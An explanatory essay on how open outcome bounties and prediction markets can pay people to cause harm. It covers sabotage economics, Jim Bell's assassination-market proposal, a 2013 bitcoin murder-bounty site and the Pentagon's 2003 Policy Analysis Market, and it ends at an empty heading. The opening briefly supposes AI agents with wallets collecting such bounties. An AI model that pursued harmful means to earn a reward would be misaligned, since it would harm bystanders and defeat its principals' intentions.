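# How outcome bounties open to anyone can reward harmful means, including by AI agents

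## What an outcome bounty is and when it pays someone to do harm

An outcome bounty is a promise to pay for a result, whatever method produced it. Examples include the reward on a lost-dog poster and a prize for the first human-powered flight. Many are also open bounties, meaning that anyone may collect and the payer neither chooses the collectors nor identifies them in advance. Most of the appeal of this openness is that a payer can get results from people they have never heard of. The risk is that some of those people can use means that the payer, or the public, would have paid to avoid, and the payer still owes them the same sum. For example, someone who steals a dog and then returns it has met the terms on the poster.

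Bets on public events can have the same effect, even though no participant meant to offer a bounty. The collector can also be an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and acts through software tools. These agents sometimes have their own wallets or accounts.

### Paying for a result and paying for something else

An employer who pays a wage buys time and effort, and can watch how the employee uses them. *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* (Hanson, 1993) contrasts this kind of monitoring with contracting, which in its pure form pays only for results and lets anyone compete for the money. Most real arrangements mix the two. A homeowner who hires a builder pays for a finished extension, but also knows the builder's name, can visit the site, and can sue.

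An open bounty gives up nearly all of that. Hanson, writing about how to fund science, saw this as a strength because the patron of a prize does not have to know who would be good at the work or which methods suit it. On this view, the Human Genome Project could have offered a prize per base pair to whichever group first sequenced each stretch of DNA. This ignorance does the patron little harm when the worst available method is merely wasteful, but much more when the cheapest method is theft or sabotage.

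Paying for information is different again. A weather forecaster earns the same fee for correctly forecasting rain or sun, and cannot make it rain, so the fee rewards only knowledge. Hanson's own proposal in the 1993 paper was an "information prize", in which a patron would subsidise a market in assets whose value depends on the answer to some question, such as how far sea levels will rise. Researchers would profit by trading on what they found out. This works as long as the traders cannot change the answer.

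### How a bet becomes a bounty

A prediction market is an exchange for event contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes these as contracts with a binary payoff that depends on whether a specific event occurs. Usually a contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders set the price by buying and selling, so a price of 30 cents suggests they put the chance at roughly 30%. A resolution source (a sensor, a report or a judge) determines whether the contract pays.

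These markets used to be small, but trading on exchanges registered with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). That document was a June proposal about which event contracts the agency may keep off exchanges, and Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the agency approved a final version on December 4. Exchanges listed about 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, according to law professors Macey and Enriques (2026) in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*.

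Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, point out that traders can often influence the event they are betting on. The usual theory assumes that traders may know something about the event but have no direct control over it. A congressional staffer's job, for example, may give them both better information than the public has about how a vote will go and the ability to sway it.

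Suppose Ann sells Bob a contract for 2 cents that pays $1 if the local ferry stops running for a day this month. Ann would hate a stoppage but thinks one is unlikely, so she believes she is only betting against a rare event. With most buyers she would be right, because they can't stop the ferry. But if Bob can, she has promised him $1 for stopping it, and he collects the dollar even though she didn't want him to do it.

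When a person gains from an event, they have a reason to cause or permit it, which economists call moral hazard. Chad Lee-Stronach, a professor quoted in Northeastern University's *Elections, death, war*, applies the term to cases where "the bets have a causal effect on the world". The extreme case is an assassination market, which rewards a killer because its payoff depends on a named person's death.

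### Four harmful routes to the money

The most direct route is to cause the event. Colleagues run a sweepstake on which day the office fire alarm will next go off, and the one who drew Thursday sets it off on Thursday. (With an ordinary bounty, causing the outcome is the whole idea, and the harm lies in the means. With a bet, the event itself may be the harm.)

A second route is to sabotage a rival or prevent the event. At a village show with a prize for the heaviest pumpkin, a gardener can win by growing a heavier pumpkin or by cutting a neighbour's vine. A trader can do the same by buying the side of a contract that pays if something fails, then making it fail. Hanson's chapter on foul play in *Information Markets* (2006) gives the example of a company that opens a market on whether a project will meet its deadline, when many of the employees who could trade in it could also delay the project.

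Falsifying the data used to decide the payout may be easier than changing the event itself. For example, if an employer pays a bonus to staff who walk 10,000 steps a day, one of them could strap the step counter to a dog. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors to win a bet, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust*.

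The last route is to produce more of what the bounty was meant to remove. For example, a child whose parent pays a coin for each piece of litter picked up in the garden might tip out the bin to have more to collect. The dog thief also takes this route, by creating the loss that the reward was meant to repair.

Macey and Enriques use the term "corruption-prone event contracts" for contracts whose payoff depends on events that market participants can materially influence. They worry that participants may influence whether an event occurs, how it is described or how it is settled. The term covers the alarm, the deadline and the step counter. It fits the litter less well, because a contract on a single event pays once, while a bounty per item keeps paying as long as another item costs less to make than it earns.

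### The condition under which harm pays

The arithmetic is that of the economics of crime, which goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. A person compares what an offence would bring in with what it would cost, and the cost includes the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Let B be the bounty and Δ the amount by which a harmful act raises the probability of the outcome. Let c be the cost of the act to the person who does it, r the chance that someone catches them, and F the penalty in money terms. Then harm pays when

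B × Δ > c + r × F

The left side uses the *rise* in probability because a person who would probably collect anyway has little to gain by cheating. If honest work gives a 70% chance at a $10,000 prize and sabotage raises that to 90%, sabotage adds $2,000 to the expected payout.

For a bettor the bounty depends on how many contracts the money buys. A stake S at price p buys S/p contracts, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. If the bettor can bring the event about with probability q, the expected payout is Sq/p, and after subtracting the stake, harm pays when

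S × (q/p − 1) > c + r × F

The two conditions are the same. The payout S/p serves as the bounty, and if the price p was a fair estimate of the event's probability before anyone interfered, the rise in probability is q − p. Multiplying the payout by this rise gives S(q/p − 1) again.

Suppose Bob stakes $1,000 on the ferry contract at 2 cents, which gets him 50,000 contracts, and has a 60% chance of stopping the ferry. His expected payout is $30,000, so his expected profit is $29,000 before counting the cost of the act and the risk of a penalty. Suppose the act costs him $5,000 and the penalty if he is caught is equivalent to losing $100,000. If the chance of being caught is 20%, his expected costs are $25,000 and he gains $4,000 on average; if it is 40%, they are $45,000 and he loses $16,000 on average. He breaks even at a 24% chance of being caught.

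If the exchange or a court also takes back the winnings of anyone it catches, Bob keeps his payout only when he succeeds and escapes discovery. Even at a 20% chance of discovery, his expected result then falls from a $4,000 gain to a $2,000 loss, assuming success and discovery are independent. The condition also treats a 20% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $20,000, and many people would not. Bob has a 40% chance of failing and losing his stake, which will put off anyone who dislikes risk. Scruples also count as part of c, and for most people they are large enough to rule out the plan.

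Anything a person would lose if the event happened also gives them a reason not to cause it. In the deadline example, *Information Markets* supposes that each employee on the project would gain at least $200 in professional reputation if it finished on time. An employee who pays $50 for a contract worth $100 if the project is late is still at least $100 better off if it finishes on time, and so has no reason to delay it. A stranger with the same contract would profit from a delay without losing any reputation.

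Whoever sold Bob his 50,000 contracts has an incentive to guard the ferry, but a much smaller one. The sellers put the chance of a stoppage at only 2%, so making it impossible is worth $1,000 to them on average, while making it certain is worth $49,000 to Bob. When an event is unlikely and its contracts are priced low, causing it pays far more than preventing it, at least until the sellers realise that someone like Bob is trying to cause it.

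### Thin markets and moving prices

Bob's plan depends on buying 50,000 contracts at 2 cents, which is possible only if other people have put up $49,000 against a ferry stoppage. In a small market they won't have. Once he has bought the cheapest contracts, he has to pay more for the next ones. If he has only $1,000 to spend and a 20% chance of being discovered, he makes no profit once his average price passes about 2.3 cents. If he has more money and buys all 50,000 contracts at an average of 10 cents, he spends $5,000 and expects to make $25,000 on them, which exactly covers his other costs. A sudden jump in the price of an obscure contract also attracts attention, which raises r, the chance of discovery, and sellers who suspect that a buyer can cause the event will ask for more.

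This is why *Information Markets* rates thin markets as poor places to speculate on sabotage. Large financial markets hold plenty of money, but their prices mostly follow big aggregates that one person can hardly move. Hanson's closest example of someone trying this is Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who in 2002 put $20,000 into options that would gain if the company's stock fell and then set off a logic bomb in a thousand of its computers. The bomb did $3 million of damage, but the stock price did not fall, and Duronio was soon in custody. In the terms above, the act succeeded but q was still close to zero.

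The worrying contracts are therefore those on events small enough for one person to decide, in markets with enough money to make it worthwhile. Macey and Enriques observe that the danger grows as a contract gets narrower, since one player may well control the first penalty but not a team's record over a season. They also cite a bet in a fairly thin market that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power in Venezuela by the end of January 2026, which made about $485,346 on $38,533, at an average price of about 7.4 cents. They treat it as a case of inside information, so it isn't evidence of sabotage, but it shows how much a well-placed buyer can sometimes make before the price adjusts, and a saboteur would be buying from the same sellers.

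None of this protects a plain bounty, because its sum is fixed, it has no price to push up, and the collector does not have to put down a stake.

### What openness and anonymity change

When anyone can collect a bounty, harm becomes attractive if the condition holds for any one of them, rather than for a single supplier the payer has picked. If harm is profitable for one person in a million, a payer who hires a single contractor will almost never pick such a person, but an offer that reaches ten million people will reach about ten of them. Whether an open bounty makes harm attractive therefore depends on the lowest cost of causing it among everyone who could collect. For the ferry, that might be the cost to a mechanic who already has the keys.

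Whether a bounty pays someone to do harm also depends on the lowest penalty any potential claimant faces. Macey and Enriques note that officials, soldiers and athletes who misuse their position can lose their careers as well as their money. An outsider has no such career to lose, and one beyond the reach of the courts may face almost no penalty.

Openness also affects r, because a public offer removes the need to recruit anyone. In *Information Markets*, Hanson suggests that sabotage for profit is rare partly because people with money and people with the necessary skills struggle to find each other in secret, and risk exposure each time they approach someone. But an open offer also attracts honest competitors, who reduce a saboteur's chance of claiming the prize first.

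Anonymity mainly affects r. A participant in the online discussion *Small game fallacies a problem for prediction markets* argues that stock markets also reward people who harm companies, but that large gains there can be traced. Investigators looked into people who had bet against airline shares before September 11, 2001, but found no guilt. By this argument, a prediction market that banned anonymous users might be no worse than a stock exchange.

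Trading on a blockchain falls in between. The ledger permanently records every transaction, and a new account that makes a large, well-timed bet is easy to spot. But Macey and Enriques stress that the record does not reveal who owns the account. Catching someone takes several steps, and r is the product of their success rates. If investigators notice nine suspicious bets in ten, name the owner in a third of those, and prove wrongdoing in two thirds of the cases where they have named the owner, r is 20%, which is low enough for the ferry to stop in Bob's case.

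F also falls, because if nobody can identify a wallet's owner, a court cannot jail that person, and the most that anyone can seize is what the wallet holds. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when coded conditions are met, can pay a bounty without the payer learning who collected it. The effect on c is less clear. Hiding takes effort, which raises c, but a person who expects to stay unknown has less shame to fear, which lowers it.

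In the United States, a new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*. That should raise r on the exchanges it covers. Identifying traders could have a drawback inside companies, where anonymous trading lets an employee bet against a boss's optimistic forecast without fear of punishment. *Information Markets* counts this as a benefit of anonymity.

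## The assassination market argument and the first replies

A few programmers were discussing anonymous bounties on people's lives long before bitcoin. Most of them belonged to the cypherpunks, an internet mailing list whose members expected encryption to put private dealings beyond the reach of governments. In *The Cyphernomicon*, Timothy May (1994), a retired Intel engineer, set out the group's ideas as a very long list of questions and answers. Under "abhorrent markets", it lists contract killing, kidnapping and extortion, and adds that nearly anyone controversial could attract enough anonymous contributions to pay for their murder. McCullagh (2018), in *Markets in Assassination?*, quotes May as saying that he would "not be sorry" to see such markets used against most members of Congress.

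In September 1994 Doug Cutrell, another member of the list, who described himself as extremely liberal, worried that contract killing could become an openly run business and that groups such as the Ku Klux Klan could secretly raise money to oppress whole classes of people. May replied in *Black Cryptoanarchy (KKK, monopolies, contract killing)* (1994) that he had raised the subject in a 1988 manifesto and that nobody could stop it if governments allowed strong encryption. He advised potential victims to improve their physical security and announce that they would never pay extortionists. He accepted that some of them would die, and said that wars had killed more people than contract killers had.

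Jim Bell, an anarchist who had studied at MIT, turned this prediction into a political programme. His ten-part essay *Assassination Politics*, from 1995 and 1996, proposed a fund that would collect small anonymous gifts and award them to whoever correctly "predicted" the date of a named official's death. The person best placed to predict that date is someone who intends to cause the death.

May resented the attention Bell got. May (1997), in *Untraceable Contract Killings*, calls him "a relative latecomer" to an old idea. In the same discussion, Dai (1997) points out that Bell's fund was new because it let thousands of strangers pay together without having to find each other or agree on terms. Earlier versions mostly had one customer hiring one killer.

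### Bell's argument

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, Bell's case runs roughly as follows.

1. Many people would pay a little to see a particular official dead. If one American in a thousand gave $1, the bounty would come to $250,000.
2. Anonymous donors run no risk, so the money will come in.
3. A fund that pays for correct predictions will in practice pay killers, without having hired anyone.
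4. If killers can collect without anyone learning who they are, enough people will be willing to kill.
5. Officials who see the sums on their heads will stop abusing their power or resign.
6. Governments will therefore shrink to almost nothing, and armies with them, because the same funds can threaten foreign leaders.

In the condition for profitable harm, pooling raises the bounty B and anonymity lowers r, the chance of catching the killer.

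Bell's argument also depended on the moral premise that taxation is theft backed by force and that everyone on the government payroll shares in it. He concluded that killing officials counts as self-defence. *SAY WHAT?* (Bell, 1996) quotes one critic, Simon Spero, who thought the scheme impossible to defend from a classical liberal or libertarian position because it called for arbitrary violence. Bell held that a victim may use whatever force it takes to stop an aggressor, which would allow a driver to kill over a parking fine if the city refused to cancel it.

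### Whether the fund would fill

Wei Dai, a programmer on the list, raised an economic objection. If an official has many enemies, they all benefit from the official's death whether or not they paid for it. Each would rather keep their money and let the others pay, so Dai thought it "almost certain" that the scheme would fail.

That goes too far, because by the same reasoning nobody would give money to political campaigns. Robert Vroman, whose 2002 defence of the scheme circulates in a collection with Bell's essay, pointed to the many millions of dollars that Americans donate to parties each year. Free-riding would make the fund smaller than one would expect from the number of people who hate the official, but it is hard to say by how much.

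Free-riding would also change who ends up on the list. It wouldn't protect a person with one rich and determined enemy, since that enemy can't expect anyone else to pay. This conflicts with what Bell intended. He wanted the fund to threaten officials whom a million people mildly disliked and to spare private citizens with one bitter enemy.

### Who would end up on the list

Bell's readers worried that the fund would get innocent people killed. He answered with an analogy to a country where every house is kept at the same temperature and each household votes for warmer or colder. Ten thousand children who all vote for warmer can barely change the setting, because millions of other households outvote them.

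But Bell's fund has no equivalent of a vote for colder. People who want an official alive can't reduce the bounty that others have raised. If ten thousand people give $10 each, the bounty is $100,000, whatever the rest of the country thinks. An official whom 99.9% of Americans admired could still face Bell's $250,000 bounty. And since almost any decision angers one person in a thousand, the bounty would threaten a judge who frees an innocent defendant as well as one who takes bribes.

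Bell also expected competition between funds to protect the innocent. His own fund would list only people guilty of aggression. A rival might list anybody, but he thought donors would avoid it for fear of being listed themselves one day. However, a donor who boycotted the rival could still be listed, and losing one donor would barely affect the rival's chances of survival. Bell guessed that a lone payer would need $10,000 to $20,000, including the fund's commission, to have a private citizen killed, and that few people would have a motive to do it, though many people have killed for less than an inheritance is worth. Later in the essay, he conceded that he could not stop a less scrupulous fund or guarantee that nobody would die unjustly.

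His own idea of guilt was broad. It covered every government employee, though he would have treated a Forest Service worker more gently than a federal sniper. He also suggested that car owners give a cent a day towards killing car thieves. He expected donors to target anyone who tried to shut the fund down, so a prosecutor could become a target for enforcing the law against murder.

The journalist Declan McCullagh objected in 1997 that anyone with some spare change could get rid of a nosy neighbour or an irritating shop clerk. When an anonymous member of the list replied that the police would have a short list of suspects, May called this nonsense, arguing that nobody could prove who had arranged the killing. May underrated the police, who can search a suspect's home and question their friends, but McCullagh's worry was fair. As Bell himself observed, police solve most murders through witnesses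 or an earlier relationship between killer and victim, and a bounty can attract a killer who has never met the victim.

Bell had more trouble with extortion, since someone could threaten to put a bounty on a rich person unless they paid. He decided that nobody would pay, because paying would not prevent a second demand, and so nobody would make the threat. But protection rackets make their money from repeated demands, and *Information Markets* mentions criminals who extorted large companies after first showing how much damage they could do. May advised never paying, but unlike Bell he acknowledged that refusing could have bad consequences.

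### Natural deaths and unpaid killers

Bell's fund would pay for a correct prediction of the date of a death, whether the cause was a heart attack or a shooting. He wanted this so that donors could say they had rewarded a forecast and had nothing to do with a murder. Paying for natural deaths as well hardly weakens the incentive to kill. Bell estimated that a 50-year-old with another 30 years to live could die on any of about 10,000 dates. With a $250,000 bounty, a random guess is therefore worth about $25, while someone with a 60% chance of causing the death on a chosen day can expect $150,000.

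A dying official's doctors and relatives could predict the date of death much better than a random guesser, and the fund might pay them more often than it paid killers. Donors would be disappointed, but the reward for killing a healthy official would be as large as before.

The alternative is to pay only for killings. The Independent reported that a website called Assassination Market, which came to public attention in 2013, required killers to prove they were responsible. This requirement excludes natural deaths, but it means the operator can no longer pretend to be rewarding forecasts.

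A killer also has to believe the money will arrive. Bell thought published proof of past payments would reassure donors and killers, but the first killer has no past payments to look at. An anonymous operator can keep the money, and the killer can't sue to get it. To someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of payment, a $250,000 bounty is worth $25,000, for the same crime and the same risk of prison. Digital Trends noted in 2013 that many of the sites then advertising murder for bitcoin could easily be scams.

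### Whether officials would give in

Bell expected that if the money came in and everyone trusted the fund, hardly anyone "above the level of county commissioner" would risk staying in office. But a threatened official can hire guards or send the police after the fund. McCullagh points out that a public bounty, unlike a private deal with a killer, warns its target. In the terms of the condition, this warning raises the killer's costs.

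One of Bell's correspondents predicted that the authorities would quickly and quietly shut down anyone who set up such a fund. In April 1997, before anyone had done so, about 20 armed agents from at least three federal agencies raided the house in Vancouver, Washington, where Bell reportedly lived with his elderly parents, according to Painter (1997) in *The Oregonian*. *Jim Bell article excerpt* (1998) describes an affidavit in which an Internal Revenue Service inspector alleged that Bell had used false Social Security numbers and held the home addresses of a handful of the agency's staff. The inspector concluded that Bell planned to overthrow the government. No officials had resigned in the absence of a fund, but the raid makes it hard to believe that they would have responded to a working one by resigning.

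### When an ordinary market becomes an assassination market

Bell set out to reward killing, but Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who coined the term "smart contract", argued that any sufficiently large market on a particular person's death is an assassination market, whatever its founders intend. He thought people missed this because they habitually treated prediction markets purely as ways to collect information, when they also change people's incentives outside the market.

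This works the same way as the ferry contract. If contracts on a leader's death within the year trade at 1 cent, someone who manages to buy 250,000 of them pays $2,500. If the leader dies that year, the buyer collects Bell's $250,000, almost all of it from people who bet that the leader would live.

If there is any sum for which somebody would kill, Szabo's claim follows from the condition for profitable harm. The possible payout grows with the market, while the cost of the act and the length of a prison sentence stay roughly the same, so the payout is large enough once the market reaches some size. That size is hard to know. It would be far larger for a guarded president than for a retired singer, and a larger bet also attracts more attention. If size is ignored, every bet on a football match would count as a bounty for injuring the players, and the government bond market would count as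 a market in the deaths of presidents. Those incentives exist, but they are usually too small or too uncertain for anyone to act on.

### Hanson's comparison with the stock market

Robin Hanson, who had debated the subject with May before the *Cyphernomicon* appeared, thought people exaggerated the danger. He argued that stock markets have long let anyone profit from attacking a company, by betting that its share price will fall and then burning down a factory. If such rewards led to much sabotage, there should be plenty of cases by now.

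In his chapter of *Information Markets*, Hanson looked for cases of people using financial markets to profit from sabotage. Some people had suspected that whoever poisoned Tylenol painkillers in 1982 wanted to profit from a fall in the maker's shares. The shares did fall, as airline shares did on September 11, 2001. One study also found that Israeli stock and currency prices respond to suicide bombings. So a well-informed attacker could have made money, but nobody ever linked a trade to the poisonings, and Hanson knew of no one who had profited from sabotage this way.

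His later post *Market Sabotage is Rare* adds a 2010 case in which someone bet against a European company's shares and then poisoned its chief executive. The victim survived and the authorities caught the poisoner. The closest to a success that Hanson found was criminals who sold a company's shares and then attacked it with ransomware or stole its data. Neither of his lists includes the man who bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund in 2017 after betting against its shares.

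Hanson largely accepts the rejoinder that investigators can trace large stock positions, and his first recommendation to anyone worried about sabotage is to make sure they can subpoena trading records. Bell designed his fund so that there would be no useful records to subpoena. The shortage of stock market saboteurs is therefore good evidence about markets where r is high, but much weaker evidence about anonymous ones.

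The payoffs differ as well. Suppose a chief executive's death would take 5% off the share price. Someone who bets $10,000 against the shares would make $500. The same $10,000 spent on contracts on the death, at 1 cent each, would pay $1 million if other traders had put up that much. (Stock options would raise the first figure, but rarely to anything near the second.)

Most prediction markets attract little trading, so other traders usually will not have put up that much. Hanson's reply is strongest in such markets, but the recent growth in trading has weakened it. Hanson also makes an exception for events that are far easier to influence than a share price, and one person with a gun can cause a death much more easily than change the value of a large company.

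### The 2013 website

Someone eventually built a version of Bell's fund. NextBillion's *Meet ‘Assassination Market’ Creator Who’s Crowdfunding Murder With Bitcoins* (2013) reprints the opening of a November 2013 report on Assassination Market, a site where anyone could anonymously add bitcoins to a bounty on a government official. The founder used the pseudonym Kuwabatake Sanjuro and hoped to destroy "all governments, everywhere", according to The Independent. OCCRP's *“Dark Web” Site Aims to Finance Assassinations* (2013) calls the founder a self-described crypto-anarchist.

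The site's targets included President Barack Obama, the director of the National Security Agency, Keith Alexander, and the outgoing chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke. Bernanke's bounty was the largest, at 124.14 bitcoins, then worth about $75,000. Obama's was about 40 bitcoins. Bernanke's bounty was less than a third of what Bell expected one in a thousand Americans to contribute together, although a few rich donors could have supplied all of it.

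No one is known to have collected such a bounty. In 2013, Digital Trends knew of no public reports that any such site had led to a death. By July 2018 the rising price of bitcoin had taken the bounty on Bernanke to just over $1 million on paper, and McCullagh noted that he and the other two officials were still alive. McCullagh was writing during a new scare over a bet on whether Donald Trump would survive the year. Someone had placed the bet, apparently as a joke, through the decentralised prediction market Augur.

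Three people surviving for nearly five years is weak evidence of safety. If each had faced an 18% chance of being killed every year, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all three survived five years. They were also unusually well protected, at least while in office, and a would-be killer had good reason to doubt that the operator would pay. If the operator had already spent the coins or abandoned the site, the million-dollar bounty of 2018 was no incentive.

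Secrecy also limits what anyone can conclude, because the police might solve a murder without ever discovering that the killer had collected a bounty in the way Bell imagined. This matters less for famous people on a public list, since investigators and reporters would look for a link to the bounty if one of them died violently. When the victim is obscure and the bounty small, nobody may think to look.

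The lack of known killings counts against the prediction that assassination markets would inevitably take over. May had written that nobody could stop them, and Bell considered his system about as inevitable as firearms were after the invention of gunpowder. Eighteen years after Bell began his essay, the best-known attempt had raised $75,000 for its most hated target, and no government had fallen. Szabo's claim is harder to test this way because it concerns markets large enough to make somebody act, and a small fund that nobody trusts may never have come close to that size.

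## The Pentagon's terrorism futures plan of 2003

In July 2003 the US Defense Department was days away from opening registration for the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), an online prediction market on Middle East politics that most people remember as "terrorism futures". Two senators told reporters that terrorists would be able to bet on their own attacks, and the department cancelled the project the next day. Jim Bell's essay had described a fund meant to pay killers, whereas PAM's designers only wanted forecasts. The dispute was about whether their market could have rewarded killers anyway.

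### What the department paid for

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, provided the money. Robin Hanson helped design PAM, so his account in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* is well informed but not neutral. He writes that Michael Foster, who ran a quantum computing programme at the National Science Foundation, persuaded DARPA in 2000 to fund work on prediction markets. DARPA called for proposals in May 2001 and had chosen two small firms by December. Neoteric Technologies worked with professors from the University of Iowa, which already ran a market on US elections. Net Exchange, whose project was PAM, worked with Hanson and a colleague at George Mason University.

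In 2002 DARPA moved the whole programme, later named FutureMAP, into an office run by John Poindexter, a retired admiral known for his part in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. The same office was developing Total Information Awareness, a plan to search databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. On its programme page, *FutureMap*, DARPA suggested that markets could give early warning of surprises because prices react quickly to things only a few traders know. It also listed unsolved problems, including how to pay traders ethically and how to prevent manipulation.

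PAM would have covered Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. *The Policy Analysis Market* (Polk, Hanson and colleagues, 2003) describes planned regional contracts on each country's economy, civil stability and armed forces, and on US economic and military involvement there. Global contracts would track US share prices, US output, world trade, deaths from terrorism and US military deaths. Traders could also propose yes-or-no questions about "special events", which PAM's staff would approve or reject. Contracts would be settled using information from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm.

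The designers cared most about how one event affects another. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from PAM's website about whether the Jordanian monarchy would fall and whether Iraq's regime would survive a month of war. The sample prices gave a 50% chance that the regime would survive and a 30% chance that it would survive and the monarchy would fall. The monarchy therefore had a 60% chance (30/50) of falling if the regime survived. If the regime did not survive, that chance was only 10%, so an official could conclude that a long war would endanger Jordan's monarchy.

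With so many possible combinations, a trader would rarely find someone who wanted the other side of the same bet. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money over a few days made only about a dozen trades. Net Exchange then turned to an automated market maker, software that always offers a price. In the laboratory, six traders used the new methods to set 255 prices in five minutes. Such a market maker loses money to well-informed traders. By Hanson's account, the team had budgeted $50,000 for these losses, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. In Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*, he gave the limit as $100.

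The organisers announced on their website that live trading would begin on October 1 with up to 1,000 traders, rising to at least 10,000 by January (quoted in Wolf 2003, *DARPA's FutureMAP*). But the Senate had already voted to cut off the office's funding because of privacy worries about Total Information Awareness. Hanson writes that by late July the team planned to start with 100 testers, give each $100, and let the public in from January.

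Some people doubted that it could have opened even then. In the comments on a 2005 Econlib article, one sceptic pointed out that the website had five simple pages and no sign of clearing arrangements or checks against money laundering. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and that Net Exchange had delivered other markets as promised.

### Where the name came from

Hanson says it is false that the team planned to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. That is fair for PAM's main contracts, but a sample screen on the website gave critics reason to think otherwise. Charles Polk, the president of Net Exchange, had put examples in the screen's faint background that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. Looney notes that the organisers never officially listed assassinations as a likely market. However,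 Arafat's assassination would have fitted the "special events" category, and the designers' paper includes no safeguard against such contracts except the staff's power to reject them.

FutureMAP was also broader than PAM. In May 2003 DARPA described the programme to Congress using the example of forecasting a biological attack on Israel. Forrest Nelson, one of the Iowa professors, said in Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* that his group wanted a market on terrorist attacks, but with only a few traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence. The programme therefore included both terrorism futures and a market open to the public, but its designers meant them to be separate projects.

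Reporters mostly conflated the two. Hanson's *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* lists a New York Times headline about "A Futures Market On Terror Attacks" and one in The Register that began "Kill a Middle East head of state, win prizes!"

### July 28 and 29

The senators were Democrats Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan. On the afternoon of Monday, July 28, Dorgan called the plan "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", according to the transcript *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). Wyden said DARPA had spent $600,000 on PAM and the president wanted another $8 million for FutureMAP over two years. He also said he and Dorgan were relying only on the website. Neither senator mentioned a limit on bets, and no limit appears in the passages Wolf copied from the website.

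Hanson complains that nobody in Congress asked the team whether the accusations were true. He also says, wrongly, that DARPA said nothing. The Washington Times (2003) carried a statement from the agency that day, arguing that futures markets often beat expert opinion. But according to Dorgan, the department took the sample page off its website a couple of hours after the press conference.

On Tuesday morning, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to discuss rebuilding Iraq, but senators asked him about the market instead. AFP's *Pentagon terminates scheme for online betting on future terrorist attacks* (2003) reports that he said he understood the market was over and that "maybe they got too imaginative". John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, told another hearing that the Pentagon had agreed to scrap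 the plan, according to Mark's *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme* (2003).

DARPA's director confirmed this in a news release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003). He gave two unsolved problems as reasons: adversaries might manipulate the prices, and traders might lose interest if the government used the prices to prevent the attacks they were betting on. He did not mention the risk that the market would cause attacks.

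The senators were not satisfied. Later that day, Dorgan called for the department to fire whoever had thought of the plan and said that people could have bet on how many American soldiers would die, according to Federal Document Clearing House's *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon* (2003). The planned global contracts did include US military deaths.

By Thursday an official was telling reporters that Poindexter would resign. The betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether he would still have his job on August 31, and he announced that he would leave on August 29, as CBS News reported. Two months after the dispute, the government cancelled all of his office's research.

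### How much a terrorist could have won

Wyden feared that terrorists would bet to raise money and to mislead the authorities. To explain the first fear, he imagined contracts on a leader's assassination that cost 5 cents and paid $1. A $100 stake would buy 2,000 of them. In the condition for profitable harm, S is then $100, p is 0.05, and q is 1 if the plotter is certain to succeed, so the profit S × (q/p − 1) is $1,900. If stakes were limited to $30, which is closer to Hanson's "few tens of dollars", the profit would be $570.

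A gain of $1,900 is far too little to pay for an assassination. Even if the killing cost nothing and the plotter valued the penalty at a loss of only $1 million, a 0.2% chance of getting caught would wipe out the gain. The plotter would probably have made less than $1,900. If the team had spread its $50,000 subsidy evenly over the hundred or so basic markets, each would have had about $500 for winners. The rest would have had to come from other traders' losing bets, and the plotter's own buying would have raised the price.

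A group with 100 accounts could in theory have made $190,000. But during the test stage, the testers' $10,000 and the $50,000 subsidy would have been the only money in all the markets combined. Later, 10,000 traders depositing $100 each would have added $1 million, but only a small part of it would have been bet on any one question. The small stakes are therefore a complete answer for the pilot, but a good answer for the larger market only if the organisers could stop one person from using many accounts.

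Whether terrorists could have traded on their own attacks without getting caught depends on who knew the traders' names. The organisers had promised on the website that DARPA would have no access to traders' identities or funds, and Wyden said this gave terrorists "a pretty big wall to hide behind". But Polk and colleagues planned for a bank to hold all the money and know who the traders were. A court could presumably have ordered the bank to name a trader, so terrorists would have risked getting caught, although investigators might only have asked after an attack.

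Terrorists who were going to attack anyway would not have needed the bet to cover the cost of the attack or make up for the punishment. They would only have had to weigh the winnings against the extra risk of giving themselves away by betting. Some of them might have wanted the $1,900, but it would have been a small bonus rather than a reason to attack.

The objection that the market would encourage new attacks is more serious, because it concerns people who would otherwise have done nothing. Looney answers it with the same stock market comparison that Hanson made. To make $1,900 from a 4.9% fall, like the one after the September 11 attacks, someone would have to bet about $39,000 against shares. Any well-funded group could do that, and the stock market has no $100 limit to stop it from betting a hundred times as much. By comparison, PAM would have added very little temptation.

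Hanson also stressed that the team wanted forecasts of large totals, such as a whole country's economic growth, which one person can hardly affect. Deaths from terrorism are an exception, since a single large attack can dominate the total for a quarter. But a contract on whether the total would pass a middling level might have cost around 50 cents. $100 would then buy 200 contracts, and even someone who could guarantee the result would make only $100.

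### Whether prices would have warned or misled

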